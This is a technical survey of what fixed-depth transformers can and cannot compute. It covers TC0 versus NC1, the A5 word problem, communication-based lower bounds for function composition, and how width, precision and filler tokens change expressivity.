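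Horn satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a list of facts, rules of the form "if a and b, then c", and prohibitions such as "not both b and d" can all hold at once. Suppose the list says that a is true, a implies b, b implies c, a and c together imply d, and b and d cannot both be true. Then b, c and d follow in turn, which violates the prohibition, so the list cannot all hold. The usual method is to add conclusions until nothing new follows, and a chain of conclusions can be as long as the list.

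Merrill and Sabharwal include two further P-complete problems in their list of problems that log-precision transformers cannot solve. One is deciding whether a grammar generates a string when both are part of the input. The other is solving a system of linear equations Ax = b, which is P-complete only if x is required to have no negative entries. Without that requirement, known parallel methods need only about (log n)² rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal state the assumption behind their list once as L ≠ P and once as TC0 ≠ P. The second is weaker, and it is enough if the reductions are in TC0.

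The word "serial" has two meanings in this literature. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* calls a problem inherently serial if no polynomial-size threshold circuits with depth at most a power of log n can solve it. The existence of such problems within P is again an unproved assumption. The A5 problem is parallel by this definition because it needs only about log n rounds, but *Ceiling of a Task* calls it serial because it seems to need more than a constant number. The second meaning is the relevant one for a transformer with a fixed number of layers, but the distinction becomes important once the number of layers can grow.

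### The missing proof

Nobody has proved that TC0 differs from NC1. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) acknowledges this and assumes the separation for its hardness result. Papers often omit this assumption when they state that one forward pass cannot solve the A5 problem for arbitrarily long lists.

To prove that some NC1 problem lies outside TC0, one would have to show that it requires more than polynomially many threshold gates at every constant depth. Known lower bounds are far from this. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), theorists lack strong lower bounds even for depth three. Researchers are still improving the bounds for depth two when the gates may give their inputs arbitrary weights. The best of these bounds had stayed below n² gates for a decade until Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) proved a higher one in *Super-quadratic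 Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*.

The lack of progress also has an explanation. In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that many lower-bound proofs, including the proof that parity is not in AC0, implicitly contain an efficient test that distinguishes functions with small circuits from random functions. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, TC0 circuits can compute functions that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. A proof of this kind against TC0 would contradict those assumptions, so the separation probably requires a different kind of argument.

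AI systems produced a series of claimed proofs in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, so any statement that a result is unproved should be dated. In late November, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reported proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and a claimed lower bound on the number of operations needed for matrix multiplication. In December, Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* described a further, not yet peer-reviewed claim that checking a list for duplicates requires a slightly superlinear number of gates. None of these results would separate TC0 from NC1. Finding duplicates is in TC0, since a circuit can compare all pairs at once.

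*Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) studies a model of student knowledge in which concepts form a tree and a student masters a concept by mastering most of its prerequisites. The number of basic skills a student has mastered does not determine whether they have mastered the top concept. For example, with three prerequisites per concept and nine basic skills, a student with the pattern 110 110 000 (where 1 marks a mastered skill) has mastered the top concept with only four skills, while a student with 111 100 100 has five and has not. The tree has logarithmic depth, so the problem is in NC1, but proving that it lies outside TC0 would separate the two classes, which no one has yet done.

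There is an unconditional result for monotone threshold circuits, which have no NOT gates or negative weights. It concerns trees whose levels alternate between requiring all prerequisites (AND) and requiring any one of them (OR). Andrew Yao, and later Johan Håstad and Mikael Goldmann, proved that for every t, some such tree of depth t requires exponentially many gates to evaluate with a monotone threshold circuit of depth t − 1. The result carries over to trees of majorities, because a majority of a, b and 0 is a AND b, and a majority of a, b and 1 is a OR b.

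Transformers use negative weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Håstad and Goldmann noted that general threshold circuits can evaluate these trees at much lower depth. Each tree also has a fixed depth, and a circuit of that depth can evaluate it. The theorem only rules out a single depth that is enough for all of the trees.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest an easy empirical check, which is to train transformers on a candidate problem and see whether they generalise perfectly to harder instances. If they do, that is a hint that the problem is in TC0 after all. Failure would be much weaker evidence that the problem lies outside TC0. For example, the four-layer transformers that Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar trained on trees with just 27 leaves did no better than a model that saw only the total count, but they came close to perfect accuracy when also trained on the intermediate concepts.

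### Rare failures and frequent ones

A problem is in TC0 only if some family of shallow circuits solves it correctly on every input. If a problem lies outside TC0, every such family must fail on some input, but the failures could be so rare that nobody would encounter one. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* acknowledges that, for its own examples, a parallel algorithm may handle most of the instances that occur in practice.

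*Ceiling of a Task* therefore measures the best average accuracy that shallow circuits can reach. For fixed numbers d and s, it considers all threshold circuits of depth at most d and size at most n^s, which may also use random bits. The ceiling is the highest probability with which any of them gives the right answer on an input drawn from a specified distribution. The limits d and s have to come first, because at any single length n a large enough circuit could simply store all the answers. A problem can then be serial to three degrees:

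- **Inherently serial:** no family of shallow circuits is right on every input.
- **Average-case serial:** there is a fixed ε > 0 such that, for every d and s, the ceiling is at most 1 − ε once n is large enough.
- **Maximally serial:** for every d, s and k, the ceiling is at most b + n^(−k) once n is large enough, where b is the accuracy of guessing.

Word problems supply examples of each.

| Elements in the list | Ceiling for long lists | Degree |
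|---|---|---|
| Positions of a minute hand, uniformly random | 1 | Not serial |
| A5, almost always at most three that move anything | Approaches 1 | Inherently serial |
| S5, uniformly random | 1/60 | Average-case serial |
| A5, uniformly random | 1/60 | Maximally serial |

The two entries for A5 differ only in how the lists are drawn. If nearly every list contains at most three elements other than the identity, a circuit can locate them by counting and look up their product. It fails on the other lists, which are rare.

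Randomly guessing the product of a list of elements of S5 succeeds once in 120 attempts on average, but a shallow circuit can double that rate. Every element is either an even or an odd permutation, and the product is odd exactly when the list contains an odd number of odd elements. A circuit can count the odd elements, rule out half of the 120 candidates and guess among the remaining 60. This shortcut doesn't help in A5, where every element is even. No similar shortcut exists there either, because A5 is a simple group, which means that no feature that only partly identifies an element can be worked out for a product from its values for the factors.

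The absence of known shortcuts does not yet show that 1/60 is the limit. The proof, which draws on work by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola from 2013, turns any list into a random one. Let the list be g_1, …, g_n with product y. Draw random elements h_0, …, h_n of A5 and replace each g_i by

h_{i−1}^(−1) · g_i · h_i.

In the product of the new list, each of h_1, …, h_{n−1} cancels with its inverse, leaving h_0^(−1) · y · h_n. The new list is uniformly random whatever the original was, and multiplying its product by h_0 on the left and h_n^(−1) on the right recovers y.

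Suppose that some shallow circuit were right on a fraction 1/60 + n^(−k) of random lists. Running many copies of it in parallel on differently disguised versions of one list would give many estimates of y, each slightly better than a guess. A plain vote among them could still be wrong if the circuit favoured one particular error, so the combined circuit instead compares how often each of the 60 answers appears with a stored table of the original circuit's usual errors. Because A5 is simple, only the true y fits the table. The combined circuit would have polynomial size and constant depth, and it would be right on every list of that length. If no such circuit exists, no shallow circuit can beat guessing by even n^(−k).

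The lemma behind the figure of 1/60 assumes slightly more than TC0 ≠ NC1. That conjecture implies that every family of shallow circuits fails on the A5 problem at infinitely many lengths, while the lemma assumes failure at every sufficiently large length. *Ceiling of a Task* states this stronger assumption in its appendix but not in its main text. Under TC0 ≠ NC1 alone, the same proof gives the ceiling at infinitely many lengths. The assumption must also cover non-uniform circuits, because the proof uses a stored table and a fixed string of random bits for each length.

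The two versions differ only slightly. A circuit for lists of length n also handles every shorter list, because one can pad the shorter list with identity elements. If shallow circuits solved the problem at infinitely many lengths, each at most polynomially larger than the one before, they would solve it at all lengths, and TC0 would equal NC1. One assumption can hold without the other only if the next solvable length is sometimes more than polynomially larger than the last.

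## Limits proved without complexity assumptions

The claim that a fixed-depth transformer fails on the A5 problem depends on the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1. Other proofs need no conjecture because they count only the bits that attention carries from one position to another, and most of them allow unlimited computation within a position. If too few bits can reach the position where the answer must appear, the model fails whatever its weights are.

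### Hard attention and parity

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, preprint 2019, journal version 2020) gives the earliest proof of this kind. It considers transformers with unique hard attention, where each head copies from only one position, and shows how to make such a transformer ignore almost all of its input.

Fixing a small share of the input bits, chosen because many heads give them high scores, makes each vector in the first layer depend on only a few free bits. Those heads then copy from the fixed bits whatever the free bits are. The same step is repeated for each later layer. In a two-layer transformer, leaving about 71% of the remaining free bits free at each step leaves half of all the bits free at the end. In general, for any fraction C below 1, one can leave at least Cn of the n input bits free while the output depends on at most c of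 the free bits, where c does not grow with n.

The transformer therefore cannot compute parity, because flipping a free bit that does not affect the output still changes the parity. It cannot recognize balanced brackets for a similar reason. If the first fifth of the string consists of opening brackets and the last fifth of closing brackets, the middle can still make the string balanced or unbalanced, but the output depends on only a bounded number of positions in the middle.

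Hahn's method works only when fixing part of the input cannot determine the answer, so it does not apply to some similar languages. One head can recognise strings that contain only 1s by searching for a 0, because a single 0 is enough to reject the string. The method also does not apply to strings of some number of a's followed by equally many b's, where one misplaced letter is enough to reject.

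The proof for hard attention holds for any precision and any feedforward network. For softmax attention, Hahn had to assume that the network's functions are smooth. The impossibility does not fully carry over, because a hand-built softmax transformer can recognise parity. Brackets are also easier to handle when their nesting is limited. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) proves that D + 1 layers of hard attention can recognise balanced brackets nested at most D deep, and that two layers of softmax attention can generate them.

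### Composing two functions in one layer

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, object that Hahn's limits seem to apply only to unrealistically long inputs. They instead study function composition, a task closer to what people use language models for. A prompt lists n facts such as "the mother of John is Helen", then n facts such as "Helen is a doctor", and asks for the profession of John's mother. If g gives each person's mother and f gives each person's profession, the answer is f(g(John)).

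Take a single layer with H heads, each of which outputs d numbers of p bits. Peng and colleagues prove that it cannot answer all such questions if

H(d + 1)p < n log2 n.

The proof uses a problem with three people who all know x. Faye also knows the function f, Grace also knows the function g, and Xavier has to compute f(g(x)). Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but can't communicate with each other. Grace's message can be any length, so she can tell Xavier g(x). Faye doesn't know g(x), so she doesn't know which value of f Xavier needs. To be sure he can compute the answer, she has to describe the whole function.

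There are n^n possible functions, so a full description takes n log2 n bits. For n = 4, that is 256 functions and 8 bits. If Faye sends only 7 bits, she has 128 possible messages for 256 functions, so at least two functions share a message. Those two functions differ at some value z, and if g(x) is z, Xavier cannot know which answer is right.

A transformer layer would let the three people solve this problem. Faye supplies the tokens that describe f, Grace those that describe g, and Xavier those of the question. The output of one head at Xavier's position is

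(F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′).

F is the sum, over Faye's tokens, of each token's exponentiated score times its value vector. F′ is the sum of the exponentiated scores alone. The other letters stand for the same sums over Grace's and Xavier's tokens. Faye can compute F and F′ from her own tokens and send them to Xavier, which takes d + 1 numbers per head, or H(d + 1)p bits. If the layer always gave the right answer with H(d + 1)p less than n log2 n, Faye's message would be shorter than the counting argument allows.

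For example, 32 heads with 128 numbers of 16 bits each give

32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits.

This falls below n log2 n once n exceeds about 5,300. At n = 8,192, Faye would need 106,496 bits but has only 66,048, a shortfall R of 40,448. Peng and colleagues show that the layer then answers incorrectly with probability at least R / (3n log2 n), averaged over random functions and questions. This bound is 12.7% here and approaches one third as n grows. The argument cannot give a much higher bound, because Faye could use her 66,048 bits to send the first 5,080 values of f, and Xavier would then lack the value he needs in only 38% of cases.

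Peng and colleagues acknowledge that g plays very little part in the proof. The argument also applies to a prompt that lists the birthplaces of famous people and ends with "where was Einstein born?", if the answer must appear at the last token. The last token is not "Einstein", so in the first layer its query vector cannot depend on the name. Attention in that layer can bring the name to the last position, but it takes a second layer to use the name to find the birthplace. The bound therefore shows that a layer cannot use what it retrieves to decide what to retrieve next.

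Generated tokens help for the same reason, since the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next pass. But Peng and colleagues also prove that a single layer needs at least on the order of √(n/(Hdp)) generated tokens to apply a function √(n/(Hdp))/100 times in a row. With the same 32 heads, the number of applications reaches 1 only when n exceeds 655 million, so this bound does not limit models in practice.

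### A task for any number of layers

The one-layer argument fails with more layers, because later layers can use what earlier ones retrieved. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) gave the first unconditional bound for decoders with any constant number of layers. Decoders are transformers with a mask that hides later positions, and nearly all current language models are decoders.

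Their task is called L-sequential function composition. The input contains L tables z_1, …, z_L, a starting value z_0, and a query w = (w_1, …, w_(L−1)). The answer is i_L in the following chain:

i_0 = z_0

i_1 = z_1(i_0)

i_(ℓ+1) = z_(ℓ+1)(w_ℓ, i_ℓ) for ℓ = 1, …, L − 1

For L = 2, suppose z_0 is 1, the entry of z_1 under 1 is 3, and w_1 is 2. The answer is then the entry of z_2 under the pair (2, 3).

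The order of the prompt makes the task difficult. The largest table, z_L, comes first, followed by the smaller tables down to z_1, then z_0, and finally the query. Without the query, each position in z_1 could look up the matching entry of z_2, which comes earlier in the prompt, and store the result of two steps at once. With the query, the matching entry depends on w_1, which comes after the tables, so no position in them can attend to it. A position in z_1 would have to store a result for every possible w_1, and the table sizes ensure that there are too many to store.

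### The autoregressive communication model

To prove the bound, Chen and colleagues turn the transformer into a conversation between L + 2 players. One player holds each table, one holds z_0 and one holds w. The conversation has L rounds, one per layer. In each round:

1. Every player sends everything she knows to all players who hold earlier parts of the prompt.
2. Each of them replies with at most 2Hdp bits for every token that the sender holds.
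3. The sender adds the replies to what she knows. The players who replied forget what she told them.

The replies contain the same sums as Faye's message, one set for each of the sender's tokens. The forgetting corresponds to the mask, because nothing from a later position enters the vector at an earlier position. Only the replies count towards the limit, and the players can compute anything from what they know. The bound therefore covers any feedforward network, any encoding of positions and any rescaling of vectors.

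For L = 2, the difficulty is timing. In the first round, the holder of z_0 can ask for i_1, because z_1 comes earlier in the prompt, but she doesn't know w_1, so she can't ask for the right entry of z_2 in the second round. The holder of w knows w_1 but learns i_1 from the holder of z_0 only in the second round, so she would need a third round to ask for the entry of z_2 under (w_1, i_1).

This explains why the obvious strategy fails, but a proof has to exclude every other strategy, including clever ways of packing many table entries into one reply. Chen and colleagues do this with what they call an indistinguishable decomposition. After ℓ rounds, it consists of two collections:

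- contents for the tables z_ℓ, …, z_L, all of which lead to exactly the same replies to the later players
- contents for everything after them in the prompt, chosen so that many different values of i_(ℓ−1) can still occur

The later players cannot tell which contents from the first collection the tables have. The proof builds the collections one round at a time. It first fixes a set of possible contents for z_ℓ that the later players cannot tell apart. These players therefore send the same messages in the next round for all of those contents, so the replies cannot depend on which one z_ℓ has. This keeps the number of possible reply patterns low. By the pigeonhole principle, one pattern must fit a large share of the remaining tables, and the proof keeps those tables.

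After L rounds, the holder of w still cannot tell apart the tables z_L in some large set. She must give the same answer for all of them, which can be correct only if they agree on every entry that the chain might still reach. But there are many such entries, and the set is too large for all its tables to agree on them. So two of the tables require different answers, and she gets at least one of them wrong.

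### How weak the threshold is

The theorem states that a decoder with L layers cannot solve L-sequential function composition on prompts of n tokens if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

The result holds for L up to roughly log log n. The exponent is 1/16 for one layer, and each additional layer divides it by 16. The last column below is for a model with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, so Hdp is 65,536.

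| Layers | Exponent | Largest Hdp covered at n = 1,000,000 | Prompt length needed to cover Hdp = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 2.4 | 10^77 |
| 2 | 1/256 | 1.06 | 10^1,233 |
| 3 | 1/4,096 | 1.003 | 10^19,728 |
| 4 | 1/65,536 | 1.0002 | 10^315,653 |

Hdp is at least p, and just numbering a million positions takes about 20 bits, so at that length the theorem covers no useful transformer, not even one with a single layer. For one layer, the task is essentially the question about Einstein's birthplace, and the bound by Peng and colleagues already applies at a few thousand facts. The multi-layer theorem matters because it shows that, for any fixed number of layers, Hdp must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n, possibly a very small one.

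### What one more layer or a few tokens can do

A decoder with L + 1 layers can solve the same task with one head per layer and a width that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n (polylogarithmically). The first layer brings z_0 to the last position, and each further layer looks up one entry. In the lookup head that Chen and colleagues describe, each position stores its address in binary, along with a copy that has every bit flipped. The score for the correct address then exceeds every other score by at least (log n)², so after the softmax the other positions together have almost no weight, even when there are n of them.

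One extra layer thus reduces the required size from a power of n to a power of log n, which is an unconditional trade-off between depth and width. Researchers have studied such trade-offs extensively for ordinary feedforward networks, but Chen and colleagues note that existing proofs cover only networks with two or three layers or functions that oscillate very rapidly. Proving a trade-off for well-behaved functions in networks with four or more layers would run into the same obstacles as proving lower bounds for circuits.

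Generating tokens works as well as adding layers here. A single layer with polylogarithmic width can solve the task if it writes each intermediate value i_ℓ as a token and reads it back in the next pass. This was the first unconditional proof that a chain of thought makes some task exponentially easier. Earlier arguments showed that a chain of thought can solve P-complete problems, but they relied on the conjecture that these problems lie outside TC0.

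An encoder, which has no mask, needs even fewer layers. Its first layer copies w to every position, and each table entry can then look up its successor. The next layers combine two steps into four, four into eight, and so on, for a total of at most 2 log2 L + 1 layers. For L = 64, that is 13 layers, whereas a decoder with 64 layers needs a width that grows as a power of n. If the prompt began with w, however, the doubling method would also work in a decoder, because every table entry could attend to w and each lookup goes back to an earlier table.

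### Why the proof stops at encoders

The proof requires that the players holding the large tables receive no information from later players. In an encoder, however, information flows in both directions, and all n positions can contribute to the computation. Hahn had already suggested that unconditional bounds for such transformers would imply major new results about circuits, and Chen and colleagues worked out the argument.

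The output of a symmetric gate, such as a majority gate, depends only on how many of its inputs are 1. An encoder with 6D layers can simulate any circuit of symmetric gates of depth D, and if the circuit has s wires, Hdp needs to be only about (s/n)². A proof that 18-layer encoders need an Hdp of at least n^0.1 for some task would therefore imply that depth-3 circuits of symmetric gates need at least about n^1.05 wires for it. Complexity theorists have no nontrivial lower bound of this kind even for circuits whose number of wires is proportional to n.

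The simulation allows different weights at each position. If every position uses the same weights, a lower bound on size follows easily from a standard theorem about running time. Chen and colleagues consider that bound uninteresting because it shows only that the weights contain too little information, not that attention itself is weak.

Existing lower bounds for threshold circuits are also too low to exclude any encoder. The best bounds are n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires at depth d, for some constant c > 1, but a circuit that simulates just one attention layer already needs about n² wires.

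### Two kinds of limit

The composition bounds and the TC0 bound restrict different things.

| | TC0 bound | Composition bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture needed to exclude a specific task | Usually, such as TC0 ≠ NC1 for A5 | None |
| Computation within a position | Must itself have shallow circuits | Unlimited |
| Effect of polynomial width | Bound still holds | Task becomes solvable |
| Effect of one more layer | Bound still holds | Task becomes solvable at small width |
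| Encoders | Covered | Covered for one layer only |

The composition bounds do not apply at polynomial width because they rely on a layer moving too few bits between positions. If Hdp is somewhat larger than n log n, a single layer can bring the whole prompt to the last position, where the feedforward network can work out the answer. The TC0 bound still applies at polynomial width because it limits the number of sequential steps rather than the flow of information.

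The tasks also differ in difficulty. Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues point out in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) that the task of Chen and colleagues is a variant of the iterated index function, which repeatedly looks up an entry in a list. Any fixed number of lookups in a row is in AC0, so a narrow decoder can fail on a task that lies well inside TC0. The unconditional proofs therefore establish a real limit of attention, but they cannot replace the conjecture in showing that a problem needs more depth than any fixed-depth transformer has.

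### Extensions from 2026

Arunachalam and colleagues built a harder version of the lookup task, with several copies of each table and index. They prove that to solve it, any constant-depth decoder needs a width that grows as a power of n. A quantum circuit of depth proportional to log log n, followed by a single AND gate, can solve the same task. Their bound on the width is polynomially weaker than the one it builds on, so it places no further limit on models of realistic size.

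*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to hybrids that add many layers of a recurrent form of attention that takes less compute. It also studies sparse attention, in which each position attends in full to only a few blocks of B tokens and to summaries of the rest. The task is to decide whether the current number in a list and some earlier one add up to a multiple of a given M. One layer of full attention can do this with a single head and three numbers of log n bits each. With sparse attention, Hdp must be at least proportional to B log n.

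Peng and colleagues asked what kind of attention layer their proof would not apply to. *Poly-attention* (2026) describes one whose scores can depend on more than two positions at once, so that a single head can compose t functions. The mechanism must be powerful enough for the number of functions being composed. Strassen attention, a related mechanism, needs almost n heads to compose three functions in one layer.

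*On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that, when the vectors are small, computing L layers of H heads on N tokens takes about LHN² steps, assuming a standard conjecture about logical satisfiability. This rules out large shortcuts in running the network but does not limit which functions it can compute.

Several newer proofs concern models that read input from left to right with limited memory. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) uses a theorem by Emanuele Viola and Avi Wigderson about q + 1 players who each speak once, in a fixed order. The players need at least on the order of n^(1/q) bits to compose q functions. The exponent 1/q shrinks much more slowly than 2^(−4L), but the players also have far fewer chances to communicate.

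*On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) studies state-space models, a family of such left-to-right networks, and warns against applying composition bounds to every task with several steps. Any step-by-step computation is formally a composition of functions, but the proofs require each function to appear in the prompt as an explicit table. A program with 100 bits of working memory has 2^100 possible states, so a table listing the next state for each one would need 2^100 entries. The bounds carry over to another problem only if one can translate composition into that problem without greatly enlarging the input or changing the order in which the model reads the tables.

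## What width, precision, padding and training data can add

With the number of layers fixed, a designer can still widen each layer, use more bits per number, append extra tokens to the input or train on more data. A single pass stays in TC0 with any of these changes, as long as the width and the number of extra tokens grow no faster than a polynomial in n. The changes do affect which problems inside TC0 a model can solve, and up to what input length it can solve problems outside TC0.

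### Width

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input length n, for example as n^10. Since the width changes with n, each input length has its own network, and the theorem requires that a machine with memory proportional to log n can compute each network's weights.

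The circuit contains these weights as constants. The vectors are now too wide for lookup tables, so the circuit does the arithmetic directly, as in Chiang's proof. Each entry a layer computes by matrix multiplication is a sum of polynomially many products, so a wider layer needs more gates but no more levels.

If TC0 differs from NC1, the width a fixed-depth transformer needs to solve the A5 problem grows faster than any polynomial. Merrill and Sabharwal sometimes call this growth exponential, but the exponential rate comes from a curve they fitted to their training runs, not from the theorem.

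### Lookup tables

Exponential width removes the limit altogether. Attention first brings the whole input to the last position. If position j puts its bit into entry j of its value vector, a plain average over all positions contains all n bits, each divided by n. The feedforward network multiplies by n and then needs one hidden unit for each possible input. For the input 101, the unit computes

x1 + (1 − x2) + x3 − 2

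and sets negative results to zero. This gives 1 for 101 and 0 for the other seven inputs. The network's second matrix attaches the stored answer to each unit, so a single layer with 2^n hidden units can compute any function of n bits. The sequential work has only moved, because whoever builds the table has to compute all 2^n answers beforehand.

Smaller tables can shorten a computation without replacing all of it. To multiply a list of 1,024 elements of A5, a network can split the list into blocks, look up the products of all the blocks in parallel, and then repeat the process on those products.

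| Elements per block | Rounds | Rows in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3,600 |
| 4 | 5 | 12,960,000 |
| 32 | 2 | about 10^57 |
| 1,024 | 1 | about 10^1,821 |

With k rounds, where k is fixed, each block has n^(1/k) elements and the table has 60^(n^(1/k)) rows. For k = 2 the table has 60^√n rows, which grows faster than any polynomial in n but far more slowly than 60^n. A model with enough layers for two rounds can therefore solve the A5 problem with width that grows more slowly than exponentially in n.

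### Where moderate width replaces depth

Width can replace depth when the difficulty lies in moving information. In *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks*, Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025) study graphs with n vertices, where each vertex has one token that lists its links as n bits. One task is to find two vertices that link to each other. They prove, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that the product of width, precision, heads and layers must be at least proportional to n. With a width of √n and few heads, the number of layers must therefore grow almost as fast as √n.

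With a width proportional to n, two layers are enough to detect a pair of vertices with links in both directions. The attention weights reproduce the table of links, so a layer can multiply by that table. After ℓ multiplications, the entry for vertices i and j is the number of routes of ℓ links from i to j. If a vertex has a route of two links back to itself, it belongs to such a pair. The task is in AC0, since a circuit can check all pairs at once. This result is therefore consistent with the width theorem.

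Another of their results seems to contradict the TC0 limit. The task is to decide whether a graph is one cycle through all n vertices or two cycles of half that length. Under a standard conjecture about parallel computers, a transformer of width n^0.99 needs a number of layers proportional to log n for this task, but Yehudai and colleagues solve it with two layers and a width proportional to n. They also sketch a randomised method that decides whether any graph is connected, using a constant number of layers and a width of about n(log n)³. Connectivity lies outside TC0 if TC0 differs from L.

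This is because Yehudai and colleagues let the feedforward network compute any function of a single vector. All n links of a cycle fit into one vector, and the feedforward network then solves the problem alone. They keep its size polynomial in their constructions but do not limit its depth, so it can follow the links one after another. An ordinary transformer's feedforward network has only two matrix multiplications. Their "constant depth" therefore counts rounds of attention but not the steps the feedforward network takes within a position.

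Some tasks need even more width in this model. Under the same conjecture, checking whether a list of path fragments forms a route that uses every link exactly once requires a width of nearly n² at constant depth. A width proportional to n² is always enough, because one vector can then hold the whole graph. Counting the copies of a pattern with k vertices requires a width of at most about n^(2 − 1/k).

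Width also adds power when the feedforward network is ordinary. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that fixed-depth transformers of polynomial width solve strictly more problems than those whose width is proportional to log n. All the additional problems are still in TC0.

### Precision

The TC0 bound allows numbers whose length grows with n, but real models use a fixed number of bits. Li and colleagues show that a transformer with constant precision, fixed depth and polynomial width computes only functions in AC0, a smaller class than TC0, if it rounds after every addition. Parity and majority are proven to lie outside AC0, so such a transformer cannot compute either one on inputs of every length, and this limit doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

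The proof depends on how rounded sums behave. A running total with a fixed number of bits has a fixed number of possible values, and adding the same number to a larger total never gives a smaller result than adding it to a smaller one. If adding a number takes the total from 0 to 1, adding it again must give at least 1, so the total cannot return to 0. Repeatedly adding the same number therefore moves the total in one direction until it stops changing, whereas parity requires it to alternate. Li and colleagues use a classical theorem about automata to show that, because the total never cycles, an AC0 circuit can compute it.

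In the common 16-bit format with 11 significant bits, a running sum of 1s stops growing at 2,048, because 2,049 has no exact representation and rounds down. In the standard 32-bit format, it stops at 16,777,216. Hardware that adds up attention weights in 32 bits can therefore count over a million tokens, so we can conclude little from the AC0 bound about such a model at the input lengths people use.

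The bound is TC0 again with log precision. Merrill and Sabharwal's original proof assumes that sums are rounded only at the end, but Li and colleagues show that the bound still holds with rounding after each addition for fixed-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits after the point. They leave open whether this is also true for floating-point numbers.

For every number of bits p, *Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) describes a version of the string equality problem that a one-layer transformer can solve with p bits of fixed-point precision but not with p − 1. The transformer that solves it compares the first halves of the strings in the numerator of the attention average and the second halves in the denominator. The result holds for one layer and one encoding of the strings. String equality is in AC0, so the lack of a bit limits what that one layer can do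 and has no bearing on TC0.

### Filler tokens

Filler tokens, also called padding or pause tokens, are tokens such as dots added after the input. They carry no information, but each one gives the model another position with its own vector. Without them, a transformer reading n tokens compares about n² pairs of positions in each layer, while a TC0 circuit may have n^5 gates or more. With enough filler tokens, the transformer has a position for every gate.

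London and Kanade, in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, assign a filler token to each gate and each wire of a circuit. The position vectors describe the circuit, so each token attends to the tokens it depends on. One layer copies the values of inputs and gates to the wires that leave them. The next layer adds up the values on the wires that enter each gate and applies the gate's threshold, so two layers evaluate one level of the circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal's circuit evaluator works in much the same way, but it needs a description of the circuit in its input.

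With this general method, computing the parity of 1,000 bits would take about a million filler tokens, because the majority-gate circuit for it has 2,001 gates and about a million wires. A hand-built transformer can compute parity without any filler tokens.

With polynomially many filler tokens or polynomial width, the upper bounds become equalities. The models in this table can compute everything in the class and nothing else:

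| Source | Precision | Width | Filler tokens | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Constant | Polynomial | None | AC0 |
| Li and colleagues | log n | Polynomial | None | TC0 |
| London and Kanade | Constant | log n | Polynomial | AC0 |
| London and Kanade | log n | log n | Polynomial | TC0 |
| Svete and colleagues | Constant | log n to polynomial | Polynomial | AC0 |
| Svete and colleagues | log n to polynomial | Constant to polynomial | Polynomial | TC0 |

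Li and colleagues allow unrelated weights for each input length, so their classes are non-uniform. Svete and colleagues require that a machine with logarithmic memory can produce the weights and position vectors, and obtain the matching uniform classes. London and Kanade prove their equalities in both settings. Similar equalities hold for larger classes when the model repeats its layers.

### Volume

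Svete and colleagues define a transformer's volume, the number of bits it stores at each position in each layer, as its width times its precision. The volume must be at least proportional to log n, because otherwise the model cannot give each of the n positions a different label. Real models far exceed this minimum.

Once the volume is sufficient and the model has polynomially many filler tokens, the class of problems it can solve at fixed depth depends only on whether its precision grows with n. The class is the same for softmax attention and attention that averages over ties, and for any width up to a polynomial. Two models with the same volume can still differ in what they can compute. For example, twenty one-bit numbers and one 20-bit number both take up 20 bits, but the 20-bit number can hold a count of up to a million, while each one-bit number stops increasing almost at once. High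 precision can therefore make up for a small width, but a model with constant precision remains limited even at polynomial width.

Only the values the model computes during the pass need the growing precision. London and Kanade show that the weights can have constant precision without reducing the class to AC0, if the feedforward network can still apply exact thresholds. This matters because engineers often compress a trained model's weights to save memory.

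These equivalences show what a transformer can compute with some setting of its weights, which training may not find. Svete and colleagues use fixed-point arithmetic and rely on its rounding to make attention select single positions. They warn that the results, especially the upper bounds, may not carry over to floating-point numbers, which real models use.

### Whether filler tokens are necessary

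London and Kanade prove that filler tokens strictly enlarge what constant-precision transformers can compute, if each input length may have its own weights. They could not prove the same for log precision, and attribute this to the lack of strong lower bounds for TC0. But when each length has its own weights, the log-precision result already follows from the work of Li and colleagues, who show that a transformer of width log n cannot compute everything that one of polynomial width can, and that polynomial width is enough to compute everything in TC0.

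A counting argument shows why. At length n, a transformer with log width and log precision has roughly n(log n)² bits of position vectors and weights, so it can compute at most about 2^(n(log n)²) functions. But there are 2^(n³) functions of the first 3·log2 n input bits alone, so the transformer cannot compute most of them without filler tokens. Each of these functions still has a shallow circuit of polynomial size, because its lookup table has only n³ rows.

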